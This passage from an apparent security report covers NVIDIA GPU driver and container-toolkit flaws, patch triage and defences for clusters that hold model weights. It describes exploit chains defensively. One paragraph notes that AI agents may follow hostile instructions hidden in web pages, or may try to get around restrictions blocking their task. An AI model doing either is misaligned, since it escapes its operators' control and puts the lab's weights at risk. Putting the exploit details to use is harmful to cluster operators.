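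The source also lets researchers watch the closed parts at work. Yan and colleagues used it to capture the commands that the CUDA library places in the GPU's queue without going through the kernel. After each batch, the library writes to a "doorbell", a location that signals new work to the GPU. The kernel driver has to set up the library's access to that location, so the researchers changed the setup code in the open driver to make the CPU stop the program at each doorbell write. They then copied the waiting commands before letting them through. They did this to study performance, but a security team could use the same method to examine a suspicious program on a test machine. Stopping at every submission would probably be too slow for a real training run.

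An auditor who wants to know that the reviewed code is the code in use has to compile it, because NVIDIA's installer normally uses modules that NVIDIA has already compiled, at least in part. According to the project's description, reproduced in SourceForge's *NVIDIA Linux Open GPU Kernel Module*, the package includes, as a binary, the large part that doesn't depend on the operating system. NVIDIA produces the published source by processing the code it shares with its closed drivers, according to the same description.

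Under NVIDIA's instructions, the administrator removes the existing driver, runs the installer with `--no-kernel-modules`, then downloads the kernel module source from GitHub and builds it. The part that connects to Linux must be built with the same compiler tools as the kernel. The source and the rest of the driver have to come from the same release, so a lab can't keep a kernel module it has reviewed and update only the CUDA driver library. Each driver update means another build and, ideally, a review of what changed.

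Compiling the code also lets the lab add protections. In *NVIDIA Linux Open GPU Kernel Module Source*, a developer called solbjorn changed the build of an earlier release, 530.41.03, so that all of it used the same compiler settings as the Linux kernel. These include measures that make some flaws harder to exploit, such as shuffling the layout of data structures and clearing registers after use. solbjorn warned that the modified version was "not perfect", and a lab that tried the same would have to test it thoroughly with its own jobs.

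A more common benefit is likely to be a faster response in an emergency. If someone publishes a flaw in the kernel modules before NVIDIA has released a fix, a lab that already builds its own modules can correct or disable the faulty function itself. With closed modules, it could only wait or restrict access to the GPUs. Any such change should be small, because the lab has to reapply it to each new release and may get less help from NVIDIA when something breaks.

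### Signing modules and leaving some out

A lab that compiles its own modules also has to make its servers accept them. Secure Boot, a feature of a computer's start-up firmware, blocks any boot loader that lacks a trusted signature. The boot loader then checks the kernel, and administrators can set the kernel to reject modules without a trusted signature. Linux distributions such as Ubuntu sign the NVIDIA modules they package. For a module it builds itself, the lab creates a key pair, adds the public key to each server's list of trusted keys and signs the module with the private key.

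The private signing key should stay on a separate build machine. Some driver packages use DKMS, which compiles the module on each server whenever the kernel changes and can sign it with a key stored on the same disk. This is convenient, but an attacker who becomes root can use that key to sign a malicious module. A central build keeps the key off the servers and gives them all an identical file, which makes a changed copy easier to spot.

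A lab can sign a kernel module without having its source code, but signing doesn't fix flaws in the module. An attacker with root might load an old module that the lab signed before it knew of a flaw, and the kernel would accept it. The lab can prevent this by replacing its signing key after a serious flaw and making the kernel stop trusting the old one.

The driver contains five kernel modules, and few servers need all of them. CUDA jobs require nvidia.ko and usually nvidia-uvm.ko. The modules nvidia-modeset.ko and nvidia-drm.ko mostly serve displays, so servers without monitors often don't need them. The fifth, nvidia-peermem.ko, lets network cards transfer data directly to and from GPU memory, which large training runs rely on. With the open modules, Linux's own memory-sharing mechanism, DMA-BUF, can replace nvidia-peermem.ko if the cluster's network software supports it.

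An administrator can leave the unneeded modules out of the server's image and run a test job to check that nothing depended on them. This removes some device files and some code that an attacker could have used, but it doesn't shrink the two large modules that handle nearly all of a CUDA job's requests.

### What a local build cannot show about the firmware

A module that a lab has reviewed, compiled and signed still loads NVIDIA's closed firmware when it starts the GPU. The firmware files are under `/lib/firmware/nvidia`, in a directory named after the driver version, and `nvidia-smi -q` shows the firmware version in use. The lab can compare the files across its servers to find any that differ, but this would not reveal a flaw present in every copy.

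The lab also can't replace the firmware with its own build, because the GPU accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. On an H100, a small security processor in the GPU makes this check (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2025). A lab that finds a flaw in the firmware therefore has to wait for NVIDIA to fix it.

Gu and his colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University show how far experts can get without the firmware's source code. To study confidential computing on the H100, they added code to the open kernel modules to record what the driver sent to the GPU, and they substituted modified files for the CUDA library that revealed some of its activity. They then compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. They still couldn't establish which of two processors inside the GPU switches on the protected mode, because a talk by NVIDIA pointed to one and the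 patents to the other. They considered the difference harmless, since both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip. But most labs would have even less time to spend on the question, and they would be relying on the same undocumented code.

### Whether openness helps defenders or attackers

NVIDIA said in 2022 that outside review would improve the driver's quality and security. Some evidence supports this. The published header files helped Quarkslab find its two flaws. Gu and colleagues also reported their findings to NVIDIA. Yan and colleagues list other security research that followed the release, including a way to detect malicious GPU activity from the driver's internal records.

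Publishing the source may also help attackers, who can read the same files and may find the headers just as useful. They can compare the source before and after a security release to find out what NVIDIA fixed, then look for servers that still run the old version. The firmware that manages the GPU's memory remains closed, so outsiders who might have reported a flaw in it can't read its source.

Secrecy may never have given much protection. NVIDIA builds the open and closed modules from the same underlying code, so many flaws will be in both. The closed version has scrambled function names to slow reverse engineering, but a well-funded attacker could always put in the time. AI has now made this easier. In late 2026 the developer Eric Hartford used it to help reconstruct NVIDIA's kernel driver from release 580.178.04, according to *NVDRIVER will Nvidias GPU-Sperren knacken und taktet die V100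 höher* (SecurityDog, 2026).

Opening the code probably helps defenders more than attackers, because serious attackers could already study the binaries, while most labs and academic researchers would never have tried. The advantage is smaller for a lab that takes months to install updates, since each published fix gives attackers a better idea of where to look. None of this can be measured well, because nobody can count the flaws that attackers find and keep secret. The same reasoning suggests that keeping the firmware closed protects it less than it used to, while still shutting out most of the people who would help fix it.

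The way NVIDIA publishes the code also limits what outsiders can contribute. Each release appears on GitHub as one large snapshot, so a security fix is mixed in with all the other changes since the previous version, and outsiders can't follow development day by day as they can with Linux. NVIDIA accepts proposed changes from outsiders, but it merges them into its private code first and publishes them in a later release.

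### Nouveau, Nova and nvdriver

No other kernel driver is ready to replace NVIDIA's own on a training cluster, but an auditor may hear three projects proposed as ways to avoid NVIDIA's code.

Nouveau is part of Linux and began as a volunteer effort to work out how NVIDIA's hardware behaves. Since Linux 6.7 it has been able to use NVIDIA's closed GSP firmware, which it requires on the RTX 40 series and later GPUs. NVIDIA doesn't keep the firmware's interface stable, so Nouveau's developers have to update their driver each time they adopt a new version. They rely on NVIDIA's published source to do this. The Linux kernel documentation's *drm/nouveau NVIDIA GPU Driver* refers readers to a file from the R535 open modules for the format of the GSP's messages. Nouveau supports a different set of ioctls from the ones NVIDIA's CUDA library sends, so ordinary CUDA programs don't run on it. Its support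 for the GA100, the chip in the A100, is still experimental.

Nova is a newer driver for GPUs with a GSP, written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many of the memory errors behind kernel flaws. Several of its developers work for NVIDIA. In 2022 NVIDIA said that its existing code didn't follow Linux's conventions and couldn't become part of the kernel, but that it planned to work with the Linux community on something that could. Nova fits that description, though progress has been slow. *gpu: nova-core: add Turing support* (ttabi, 2026), a set of changes that an NVIDIA engineer posted in January 2026, covered the first steps of starting the GSP firmware on Turing GPUs. Support for the GA100 was partial and untested. In March, Courbot (2026), also at NVIDIA, was discussing the set's eleventh version, and most of its changes still concerned loading firmware. Nova is therefore a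 long way from running a training job, and it will need the closed firmware even when it is finished.

The third project, Hartford's nvdriver, already runs CUDA. It is also written mostly in Rust. It replaces nvidia.ko and accepts the same requests, so NVIDIA's CUDA library and programs such as PyTorch work with it unchanged, according to Linuxiac's *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support* (2026). Hartford reportedly started it because NVIDIA's open modules don't support his V100. The driver also removes limits that NVIDIA sets in software, such as the block on direct transfers between consumer GPUs and the license timer for sharing a GPU among virtual machines. A company that relied on nvdriver to avoid the license timer could end up in a dispute with its main supplier.

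Its testing falls far short of what a cluster needs. It lists support for GPU generations from Maxwell to Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, but SecurityDog reports that only the V100 has been tested thoroughly and that just three cards represent everything from Turing to Blackwell. InsiderLLM's *nvdriver Unlocks What NVIDIA Kept From You? Not Yet*, based on a reading of the code, traces the advertised V100 speedup to a default memory speed higher than NVIDIA's. At NVIDIA's normal memory speed, the two drivers perform about equally, and one user reported that a V100 froze at the higher speed.

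For a security team, the bigger problem is that nvdriver has to reimplement all the checks that keep one job out of another's memory. NVIDIA's checks have had years of use and outside scrutiny, and its security team publishes fixes. Hartford released version 0.2 on December 1, 2026, and was looking for help maintaining it. Someone with a spare V100 could learn a lot from the code, but it shouldn't run on a machine that holds valuable weights.

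## Tracking and ranking flaws in the kernel driver

A lab that keeps NVIDIA's kernel driver, as nearly all will, has to keep up with the flaws people find in it. NVIDIA announces these in security bulletins, published several times a year alongside corrected drivers. The September 30, 2026 bulletin listed 114 flaws. Administrators can't stop every machine for each flaw, so they have to decide which ones need a prompt update.

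The administrator reads NVIDIA's security bulletin, keeps the entries that apply to Linux and the installed driver branch, checks whether a job could reach the flawed code, and then sets a deadline for the update.

### Reading a bulletin

Each entry in the bulletin has a CVE number, a one- or two-sentence description, a category of programming mistake, a CVSS score and a list of possible consequences. The bulletin also lists the affected products and the fixed version for each driver branch.

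The bulletin of December 7, 2026 describes CVE-2026-65152, an error in how the Linux driver checks permissions. Schock (2026) reports in *NVIDIA-Linux-Treiber* that a user without administrator rights who can open the GPU's device files can change supposedly read-only memory shared with the host. NVIDIA scored the flaw 8.8 and listed code execution, higher privileges and leaked data among the possible results.

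The fixed versions are 580.196.11, 595.112.13 and 620.73.04, but for Tesla cards in the R620 branch the fix is already in 620.70.10. NVIDIA's bulletins still use the old product name Tesla for data-center GPUs, so the Tesla row applies to an H100. Some branches have no row. R535, for example, was among the affected Linux branches in May but isn't in Schock's list of December fixes. That doesn't mean R535 is safe, because a branch that no longer receives fixes can be missing from the table even though it still has the flaws.

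News reports and security notices are useful as alerts, but they can mislead readers about which GPUs and driver versions are affected. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) presented the September release as an update for older GPUs, so someone running H100s might have stopped reading. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)* lists R595 drivers "below" a certain version as vulnerable to a flaw from May, but for R580 it lists version 580.159.03 "or lower". An administrator running exactly 580.159.03 can't tell from the notice whether that version has the flaw or fixes it.

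Public CVE databases can also be late. Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026) dates NVIDIA's May bulletin to May 19, but its links to the individual CVE entries are dated May 26. A lab's scanner that relied on those entries would have flagged the flaws a week late.

The administrator then compares the fixed version with the one in use. `/proc/driver/nvidia/version` shows the version of the loaded kernel driver, while `modinfo nvidia` shows the version installed on disk. The two can differ after an update, because the old driver keeps running until someone reloads the modules or restarts the machine. An inventory tool that checks only the installed packages can therefore report a vulnerable server as fixed.

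### From 114 flaws to one deadline

Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) counted 98 display driver flaws in the September bulletin. The display driver package includes the kernel driver, on servers too. NVIDIA rated 63 of these flaws high severity and 35 medium. The bulletin's other 16 flaws were in vGPU, NVIDIA's software for sharing one GPU among virtual machines. They included the only critical flaw, CVE-2026-47574, which scored 9.9 and drew the most alarming headlines. None of the 16 affects a server that runs its jobs in containers without vGPU.

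The next step is to remove the entries that apply only to Windows. Security NEXT counts Windows and Linux flaws together, so the published totals don't show how many entries that would remove. At most 98 flaws apply to a Linux GPU server, and the number is probably lower. Finding the exact number requires checking the individual entries in NVIDIA's bulletin, and it will be different for a server on another driver branch.

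An exact count of the flaws isn't very important, because one driver package contains all the fixes for its branch. The administrator needs only one deadline for installing it, based on the most dangerous flaw that a job can reach. Because 63 flaws are rated high, some almost certainly affect Linux. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026) names five high-severity flaws in the driver for Linux and Windows, most of which let an attacker run code and gain higher privileges.

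To judge whether a job can reach a flaw, the administrator has to interpret a very short description. Debian's *CVE-2026-24190* reproduces a typical one, for a flaw in the "kernel mode layer" that gives a user improper access to GPU resources. It doesn't identify the faulty function or ioctl. The CVSS metrics help by showing whether an attacker needs an ordinary account or administrator rights. The administrator can also rule out a flaw in a module that the server never loads, such as one that only operates displays. If doubt remains, it's safer to assume that a job can reach the flaw, because any CUDA job can send most of the driver's ioctls.

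Some of the September flaws were in firmware, according to Security NEXT. These are harder to assess because the code is closed, but the same driver update should replace the firmware files.

Some companies set deadlines by severity. Determinate Systems, which supplies software packages, promises fixes within 7 days for critical flaws, 15 for high, 45 for medium and 90 for low, according to its *Determinate Secure Packages CVE Remediation Dashboard*. Those deadlines are for supplying a corrected package, but an operator can use them as a starting point for its own installation deadlines.

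A GPU cluster should set patching deadlines according to what runs on each machine. Seven days is a reasonable limit for a high-severity flaw on a machine where untrusted code could run alongside valuable weights. If a working exploit is public and the update isn't ready to install, the lab should immediately stop running untrusted code on the same machines as those weights. A machine that runs one well-reviewed job at a time can usually wait for the next planned downtime, provided that comes within 45 days.

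### What the scores leave out

CVE-2026-24187 was the worst flaw in the May bulletin. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24187* describes it as a use-after-free in the Linux driver, meaning that the driver keeps using memory after freeing it. By then the memory may hold other data, possibly chosen by an attacker. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* gives the flaw's score as 8.8, the same as December's.

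CVE-2026-24190, the improper access to GPU resources, scored 7.8. Secualive's *CVE-2026-24190* (2026) lists the ratings behind that score. The attacker needs local access and an ordinary account, the attack is simple and needs no help from another user, and the possible damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability is high. The flaw's "scope" is rated unchanged, which means the damage does not extend beyond the part of the system that the flawed component is responsible for.

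Changing only the scope rating raises the score from 7.8 to 8.8. Under CVSS 3.1, a flaw that needs local access can't score above 8.4 unless its scope changes. The scores of 8.8 in May and December therefore mean that NVIDIA expects an attacker to be able to cross a security boundary, such as the one between a virtual machine and its host, which is more useful for a lab to know than the one-point difference.

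The lower-scoring flaw could still matter more for weight theft, because improper access to GPU resources might let one job read another's GPU memory without gaining root access. The description is too vague to confirm this.

Two other flaws from May can wait. NVD's *CVE-2026-24198 Detail* describes a race condition, an error that depends on the timing of two operations, through which an advanced attacker could leak sensitive memory. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026051922* (2026) adds that the attacker must already be a privileged user. CVE-2026-24199 allows an ordinary user to crash or block the driver, and vuln.today gives it a score of 4.7 and an estimated 0.01% chance of exploitation. Such estimates are based largely on attacks that security companies observe, so they are probably a poor guide to the risk of a targeted attack on one of the few clusters that hold frontier models.

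Organizations rated the same bulletin differently. All the flaws in it require local access, and Cybersecurity Help rated every one low, while TechRadar reported that NVIDIA had rated most of them high. OSG (2026), a network through which research institutions share computers, also chose a high rating and considered the Linux driver flaws more relevant to its members than those in NVIDIA's model-serving software. OSG's members run jobs for many people, so local access to their machines is easy to get. An auditor who sees only "low" or "high" in a lab's records should ask who assigned the rating.

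The table applies the procedure to a Linux server that runs several users' containers without vGPU.

| Flaw | Score or rating | Main problem | Treatment on this server |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-33218 (January) | Not needed | Affects only Windows | Ignore |
| CVE-2026-24187 (May) | 8.8 | Use-after-free in the Linux driver | Update within 7 days |
| CVE-2026-24190 (May) | 7.8 | Improper access to GPU resources | Update within 7 days |
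| CVE-2026-24198 (May) | Medium | Memory leak, requires high privileges | Include in the same update |
| CVE-2026-24199 (May) | 4.7 | Denial of service | Include in the same update |
| CVE-2026-47574 (September) | 9.9 | Flaw in the vGPU manager | Ignore unless the server uses vGPU |
| CVE-2026-65152 (December) | 8.8 | Changes to read-only memory shared with the host | Update within 7 days |

### Why the September bulletin was so long

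The January 2026 bulletin listed only a handful of flaws, and at least one of them, CVE-2025-33218, affected only Windows, according to GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database. TechRadar counted 14 flaws in May's bulletin and Cybersecurity Help counted 15. September's had 114, roughly eight times as many. For a Linux server without vGPU, the severity of the worst flaw rose much less. The highest score was 8.8 in May, and in September NVIDIA rated no display driver flaw critical (9.0 or above).

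The increase may have several causes. AI-assisted search could be one, since current models can read large amounts of source code, including the open kernel modules. But no available evidence establishes that AI caused the increase, and the number of flaws doesn't show how people found them. NVIDIA may also have expanded its own testing, released a backlog of fixes together, or started giving separate numbers to flaws it would once have grouped.

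The bulletins' credits name the people who reported flaws, which could help settle the question. For CVE-2026-65152, NVIDIA credited Eric Daniels of Modal, a company that rents out GPU computing. But a name doesn't show which tools the person used, and flaws found by NVIDIA's own staff may have no credit. Quarkslab found its two flaws in 2025 by probing the driver manually. A statement from NVIDIA about its methods would be much better evidence.

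Operators should plan for more long bulletins. NVIDIA published driver fixes in October 2025 and in January, May, September and December 2026. The last two bulletins came 68 days apart, so a lab that takes three months to update its whole cluster would still have been installing the September fixes when the December ones arrived.

Bulletins also leave out flaws that NVIDIA hasn't fixed yet, so a lab that follows only the bulletins can miss them. In September, *Chaotic Eclipse Released A PoC For NVIDIA GreenSection Memory Corruption Zero-Day* (Paganini, 2026) reported that someone using the name Chaotic Eclipse had published a demonstration exploit for an NVIDIA flaw before a fix was available. Schock mentions that security researchers published two flaws in the open kernel modules in November, under the names NvRoot and ForgePtr. When such a report appears, a lab's staff should first check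 whether the flaw affects Linux and their driver branch. If it does, they should restrict which jobs can share a machine until there's a fix.

### How a crash became control of the kernel

It's risky to dismiss a flaw that appears only to crash the driver, because an attacker may be able to combine it with another. Quarkslab combined two mistakes in the open kernel modules. The first, CVE-2025-23300, stopped a thread in the kernel at a bad moment, and the second, CVE-2025-23280, left the driver using memory that had belonged to that thread.

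CUDA's unified memory system can take over memory that nvidia.ko has allocated. Some of this memory isn't tied to any GPU, so the GPU pointer (a stored memory address) in its record is null, meaning it refers to nothing. The driver tried to use that pointer without checking it. Linux recorded an error, known as an "oops", and killed the thread handling the request.

Each kernel thread has a stack, an area of memory for its temporary data. NVIDIA's driver puts a record of the current operation on the stack and stores a pointer to it in a search tree shared by the whole driver. When the operation ends normally, the driver removes the pointer. The crash interrupted the operation before the driver could do this, so the tree still pointed to the dead thread's stack after Linux freed it.

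The next time a program opened a GPU's device file, the driver followed the stale pointer. An attacker who had placed data in the freed memory could make the driver treat it as a genuine record. Quarkslab gained access to kernel memory this way and used it to give an unprivileged program root privileges.

Quarkslab tested the attack on a ThinkPad laptop with an NVIDIA T550 GPU, running Ubuntu 24.04 and version 570.86.15 of the driver. The flawed code wasn't specific to laptops, but the attack used the memory buffers of the laptop's webcam to occupy the freed stack, and GPU servers rarely have webcams. Quarkslab also expected the attack to fail in most cases on a machine under constant heavy load. After the crash, most new requests to the NVIDIA driver hung, so other users would probably notice. An attacker on a training server would therefore need a quiet period and another way to control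 the freed memory, which makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

An oops in nvidia.ko or nvidia-uvm.ko should lead to an investigation, especially if it followed an unusual job. Administrators can also set `kernel.panic_on_oops` so that Linux halts the whole machine after any oops, before the driver can follow the stale pointer. But any user who can trigger such a crash can then stop everybody's jobs on that machine.

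NVIDIA fixed the first flaw by making the driver skip the steps that need a GPU when the memory doesn't belong to one. For the second, it added a safer function that keeps the record off the stack. Quarkslab noticed that NVIDIA appeared to use this function only in the operation where the original crash occurred. Other operations still kept their records on the stack, and Quarkslab thought, but hadn't tested, that a different crash in one of them might leave the same kind of stale pointer.

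If that suspicion is correct and NVIDIA hasn't since changed the remaining code, a future null-pointer flaw could be more serious than its score indicates. Null-pointer errors were among the flaws Security NEXT listed in September. An auditor can search the installed release's source code for the old function, `threadStateInit`, and check whether it still keeps records on the stack. Finding it wouldn't prove that an attack is possible, but it would be a reason to treat a "denial of service" in the kernel modules as urgent.

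Quarkslab reported the flaws to NVIDIA on June 18, 2025. NVIDIA said in July that it couldn't reproduce them, and in August it asked Quarkslab to delay disclosure until mid-January 2026. Quarkslab refused because researchers commonly allow 90 days, but it agreed to extend its deadline to October 23. NVIDIA released the fixes on October 9, almost four months after the report. heise's *Malicious code gaps in Nvidia GPU drivers closed* lists the corrected Linux drivers as 535.274.02, 570.195.03 and 580.95.05.

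Quarkslab published its article and a complete exploit on October 14, five days after the bulletin. A lab with a 15-day limit for fixing high-severity flaws could have met that deadline and still been exposed to a public exploit for ten days. Deadlines should therefore be maximums, and someone at the lab has to keep watching for new information after setting them.

### The NHN Cloud breach

On December 6, 2026, NHN Cloud, one of South Korea's largest cloud providers, announced that someone had broken into an AI data center in its Gwangju region and installed malware. The company said the attacker had exploited vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU drivers to breach containers there.

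The breached site, South Korea's National AI Data Center, serves about 200 institutions and commercial clients and received NVIDIA's B300 GPUs in August, according to *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center via Nvidia GPU Driver* (Faisal, 2026). NHN Cloud recorded the first intrusion attempt at about 5:25 a.m. on November 29 but had not yet determined when the attacker succeeded.

The attack spread beyond the first container. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* reports that malicious code turned up on some hypervisors and that some customers' virtual servers had communicated with external addresses. NHN Cloud blocked the attacker's addresses, isolated the machines involved and revoked privileges that it believed had leaked. It also disabled the API of a management tool that the attacker had compromised. *英伟达，直线跳水！其GPU被曝重大安全漏洞* (段, 2026) adds that the company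 reported the breach to South Korea's internet security agency and was notifying affected customers individually.

NHN Cloud hasn't confirmed that personal data leaked. According to the headline of *Hackers used Nvidia GPU driver exploit in NHN Cloud malware hit* (Fadilpašić, 2026), the company says no data was stolen. But the investigation is continuing, and theft can't yet be ruled out because of the outgoing connections. AI customers would also want to know whether the attacker copied model weights or training data.

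The company hasn't disclosed the CVE, the driver version or the attacker's identity. *Удар по фундаменту ИИ. Через драйверы NVIDIA взломали национальный ИИ-центр Южной Кореи* (Antipov, 2026) reported on December 8 that the company still hadn't said which flaws the attacker used. ThreatRoundup mentions the five high-severity flaws from September but says it's unknown whether any of them were involved. NVIDIA published CVE-2026-65152 one day after NHN Cloud's announcement, but the timing alone doesn't show that the two are related, and Schock found no information about whether anyone had exploited that flaw.

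How the attacker got from the container to the hypervisors is also unclear. If the container ran directly on a host that also served as a hypervisor, a flaw in the host's driver could have been enough. If it ran inside a virtual machine, the attacker would normally have needed another flaw or a stolen administrator account to get out. The compromised management tool and the leaked privileges make the second possibility plausible, but NHN Cloud hasn't described the order of events.

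It's also unclear how the attacker first got code running. A driver flaw normally helps someone who can already run a program on the machine, such as a customer or someone with a customer's password. NHN Cloud's eventual explanation will matter to other operators because a new driver wouldn't close an entry point in a management tool. Until then, the breach is good evidence that criminals or spies consider GPU drivers worth attacking, but it doesn't show which defense would have stopped them.

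### When a lab runs only its own code

Almost every driver flaw discussed here is "local", which means an attacker must already be able to run code on the machine. Someone who maintains GPU servers for a financial company asked on NVIDIA's developer forum, in *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, whether the May fix was mandatory on a network with no outside connection, given that the flaw could only be exploited locally.

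The objection is partly right. Nobody can use such a flaw to break into a server directly from the internet, and a lab that runs only its own jobs has no hostile customers. An isolated network also makes it harder to send stolen files out. Schock likewise considers people who run only their own programs on their own computers less exposed than operators of shared servers.

But "local" describes where the attacker's code has to run, not how hard it is to get it there. A large lab lets hundreds of people start jobs, and most of them shouldn't be able to copy its best model.

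A driver flaw can help an employee who is allowed to run small experiments but has no access to the production weights. Instead of persuading a colleague to help or finding a mistake in the file permissions, the employee can submit an ordinary job, wait until it shares a machine with the production model and take over the host. Even an employee with legitimate access to the weights could use root to delete the logs of what was copied. The disconnected network offers little protection because the employee is already inside it and may be able to carry out a disk.

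An outsider who steals an account starts from the same position. The thief might get a researcher's password or login key through a fake website, without attacking the server's network services. Strong login checks make this less likely, but a lab that relies on them alone has only one barrier between a junior employee's laptop and its weights, and updating the driver adds a second.

Compromised packages are harder to exclude, because AI programs depend on many libraries written outside the lab. A disconnected cluster still gets copies of these libraries, usually from an internal server that someone fills from the internet. Malicious code in a common library would run in every job that used the library, and an unpatched driver might let the code spread from a small test job to the rest of the machine.

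Of these cases, AI agents most weaken the claim that a lab runs only its own code. Agents now write and run programs for experiments, often faster than anyone can read them, and many of those programs need a GPU. An agent may install an unsafe package or follow hostile instructions hidden in a web page it was asked to read. A capable model could also try to get around a restriction that blocks its task. Although the lab owns the agent, the code may reach the driver before anyone there has seen it.

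How often attackers use any of these routes against frontier labs isn't publicly known, so nobody can reliably calculate the risk from public information. Underestimating it would be unusually harmful, however, because a lab can't make weights secret again once someone has copied them. It makes sense to assume that at least one job on a shared cluster will eventually run hostile code.

The May update is less urgent for the operator of the disconnected network than for a public cloud, but isolation isn't a reason to skip it. If each server runs a single reviewed program and few people can log in, the operator can reasonably wait for the next maintenance period. If analysts share the GPUs or agents run code on them, the seven-day limit should apply there too.

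## Closing container escapes in the container toolkit

A flaw in the kernel driver helps an attacker who already has a program running on the machine, but one in the container toolkit can give an attacker control of the host earlier, while the container is still starting. NVIDIA disclosed at least eight toolkit flaws between September 2024 and July 2026, and attacks using most of them start with a malicious container image.

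### Root on the host, files from a stranger

On the host, a container's files sit in an ordinary directory, and the toolkit changes that directory as root when it adds the GPU libraries.

Symbolic links make it dangerous for the toolkit to follow a container's paths from the host. A symbolic link is a file that points to another path, and Linux follows it automatically. A program inside the container that follows a link to `/` reaches the top of the container's own files, but a program on the host that follows the same link reaches the top of the host's files. Because whoever built the image chose its files and links, the toolkit has to translate every path it finds in the container and make sure that the result is still inside the container's directory.

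A mistake in the toolkit's older hook can do more damage because the hook runs before the container's main restrictions take effect. If it follows a bad link, it does so with full root privileges.

### CVE-2024-0132: checking a path and using it later

The first serious flaw came from a feature called CUDA forward compatibility. An image can include newer copies of some NVIDIA libraries so that programs built with a recent version of CUDA run on a host with an older driver. The toolkit searched one directory of the image for these copies and mounted them where programs would find them. This looked harmless because the source and destination of each mount were supposed to be inside the container.

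The toolkit first listed the matching files, followed any links and confirmed that the results were inside the container. It then mounted the files one by one without checking again. Wiz found that the container's contents could change between the check and the mounts. An attacker could build an image in which the first mount replaced the contents of the directory holding the second file. The second file's path, which had led to an ordinary file during the check, then led out of the container, and Linux mounted the host's root directory inside the container.

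Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. Exploiting such errors often depends on timing, and the severity vector in OSV's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024) rates the attack's complexity as high. Wiz's version didn't depend on timing, because the toolkit itself made the change that defeated its check. The bulletin's description of the flaw as a race condition is therefore not a good reason to delay the fix.

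The host's files appeared in the container read-only. That access may be enough to steal model weights, since a server's disk often holds a copy of the weights, the key that decrypts them, or a password for the storage system they came from. Wiz's researchers then sent commands to Docker's socket, which a read-only mount doesn't block, and started a second container with full privileges. From there they could change any file, watch network traffic, and use a debugger to read the memory of other programs on the machine, including any weights loaded there.

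Wiz found that the flaw was exploitable at several cloud providers, and in some cases an attacker could have used it to take over a whole Kubernetes cluster shared by different customers. The flaw also affected gVisor.

### The first fix and its bypass

Wiz reported the flaw on September 1, 2024, and NVIDIA released version 1.16.2 to fix it on September 26. According to NVIDIA's release notes, the toolkit now skips directories and symbolic links when it mounts libraries, which seems to be the relevant change. This removed what the reported attack relied on, but the toolkit still checked its paths first and used them later.

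In October, researchers at the security company Trend Micro examined the new version and found that a specially made container could still reach the host's files (*Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data*). Wiz credits NVIDIA's security team with noticing that the patch was incomplete. The bypass got its own identifier, CVE-2025-23359. NVIDIA announced the fix, version 1.17.4, on February 11, 2025, 138 days after the first fix.

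For those 138 days, a host promptly updated to 1.16.2 was still open to anyone who had studied the patch as closely as Trend Micro had. A vulnerability scanner would have reported the host as fixed, because it compares the installed version with a published list. Wiz helped by withholding its technical details until the second fix was out, but the toolkit's source code is public and anyone could compare the two versions.

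Trend Micro advises customers to test security patches themselves, but few labs could have tested this one because the details of the attack were still secret. It is more practical to keep temporary restrictions for a while after the first fix for a serious toolkit flaw. For example, a lab that had banned outside images from its GPU hosts in September 2024 would have lost little by keeping the ban until spring 2025.

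Version 1.17.4 took a different approach from 1.16.2 by no longer mounting compatibility libraries from the container by default, which removes the attack path. Administrators can restore the old behavior with the `allow-cuda-compat-libs-from-container` setting, and Trend Micro found that 1.17.4 was exploitable only with that setting on. An auditor should search the toolkit's configuration for it, because somebody may have turned it on to get an old job working.

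Trend Micro also described a way to overload a host that runs Docker. If containers start with several mounts of a particular shared type, entries for those mounts can stay in the host's mount table after the containers end. The table grows until Docker can't start new containers and administrators can't log in over the network. Docker's security team replied that anyone with access to Docker's API effectively has root already. That is fair, but the table's size is still worth monitoring because unexplained growth can be an early sign that someone is experimenting with mounts.

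### CVE-2024-0134 and CVE-2024-0135

Between the two fixes, NVIDIA repaired other weaknesses of the same kind. One was CVE-2024-0134, which GCVE (2024) dates to November 5, 2024. A crafted image could make the toolkit create links outside the container's directory as the container started. Version 1.17.0 fixed the flaw.

CVE-2024-0135 let a crafted image modify a program file on the host. Wiz's *CVE-2024-0135* gives it a score of 7.6 and lists high privileges and the help of another user as requirements for the attack. The toolkit runs ldconfig, the standard Linux program that indexes a system's libraries, on each new container so that programs can find the GPU libraries. Version 1.17.3 fixed the flaw by changing this step. The toolkit now runs a temporary copy of the host's ldconfig, which keeps the original out of reach, and by default it refuses to use an ldconfig that comes from the container.

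The same release fixed CVE-2024-0136, which has the same score but affects only nondefault configurations of the toolkit, according to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2024-0136* (2025).

### CVE-2025-23266: a root process with the image's settings

Some users needed the compatibility feature that version 1.17.4 had disabled, so NVIDIA restored it in 1.17.5 as a separate hook named `enable-cuda-compat`. This hook contained the next critical flaw, which its finders called NVIDIAScape.

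Every Linux program receives environment variables, which are named settings, from the program that starts it. A container image can define them for the job inside it, and most do. One variable, `LD_PRELOAD`, makes Linux load a specified library into a program before any others. People use it for debugging and for swapping in faster memory allocators.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that hooks of this type inherit the image's environment variables unless configured not to, and NVIDIA hadn't configured them that way. The hook ran with root privileges on the host, and its working directory was the container's file system. An image could therefore set `LD_PRELOAD` to one of its own files, and the hook would load and run the attacker's code as root on the host. Linux ignores `LD_PRELOAD` when an ordinary user starts a program that gains extra privileges, but this safeguard doesn't apply when a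 root process starts the program.

The attack needed only a three-line Dockerfile. NVIDIA scored the flaw 9.0, the same as CVE-2024-0132, but it gave the attacker root immediately, whereas the earlier flaw gave read access first and required a second step to become root.

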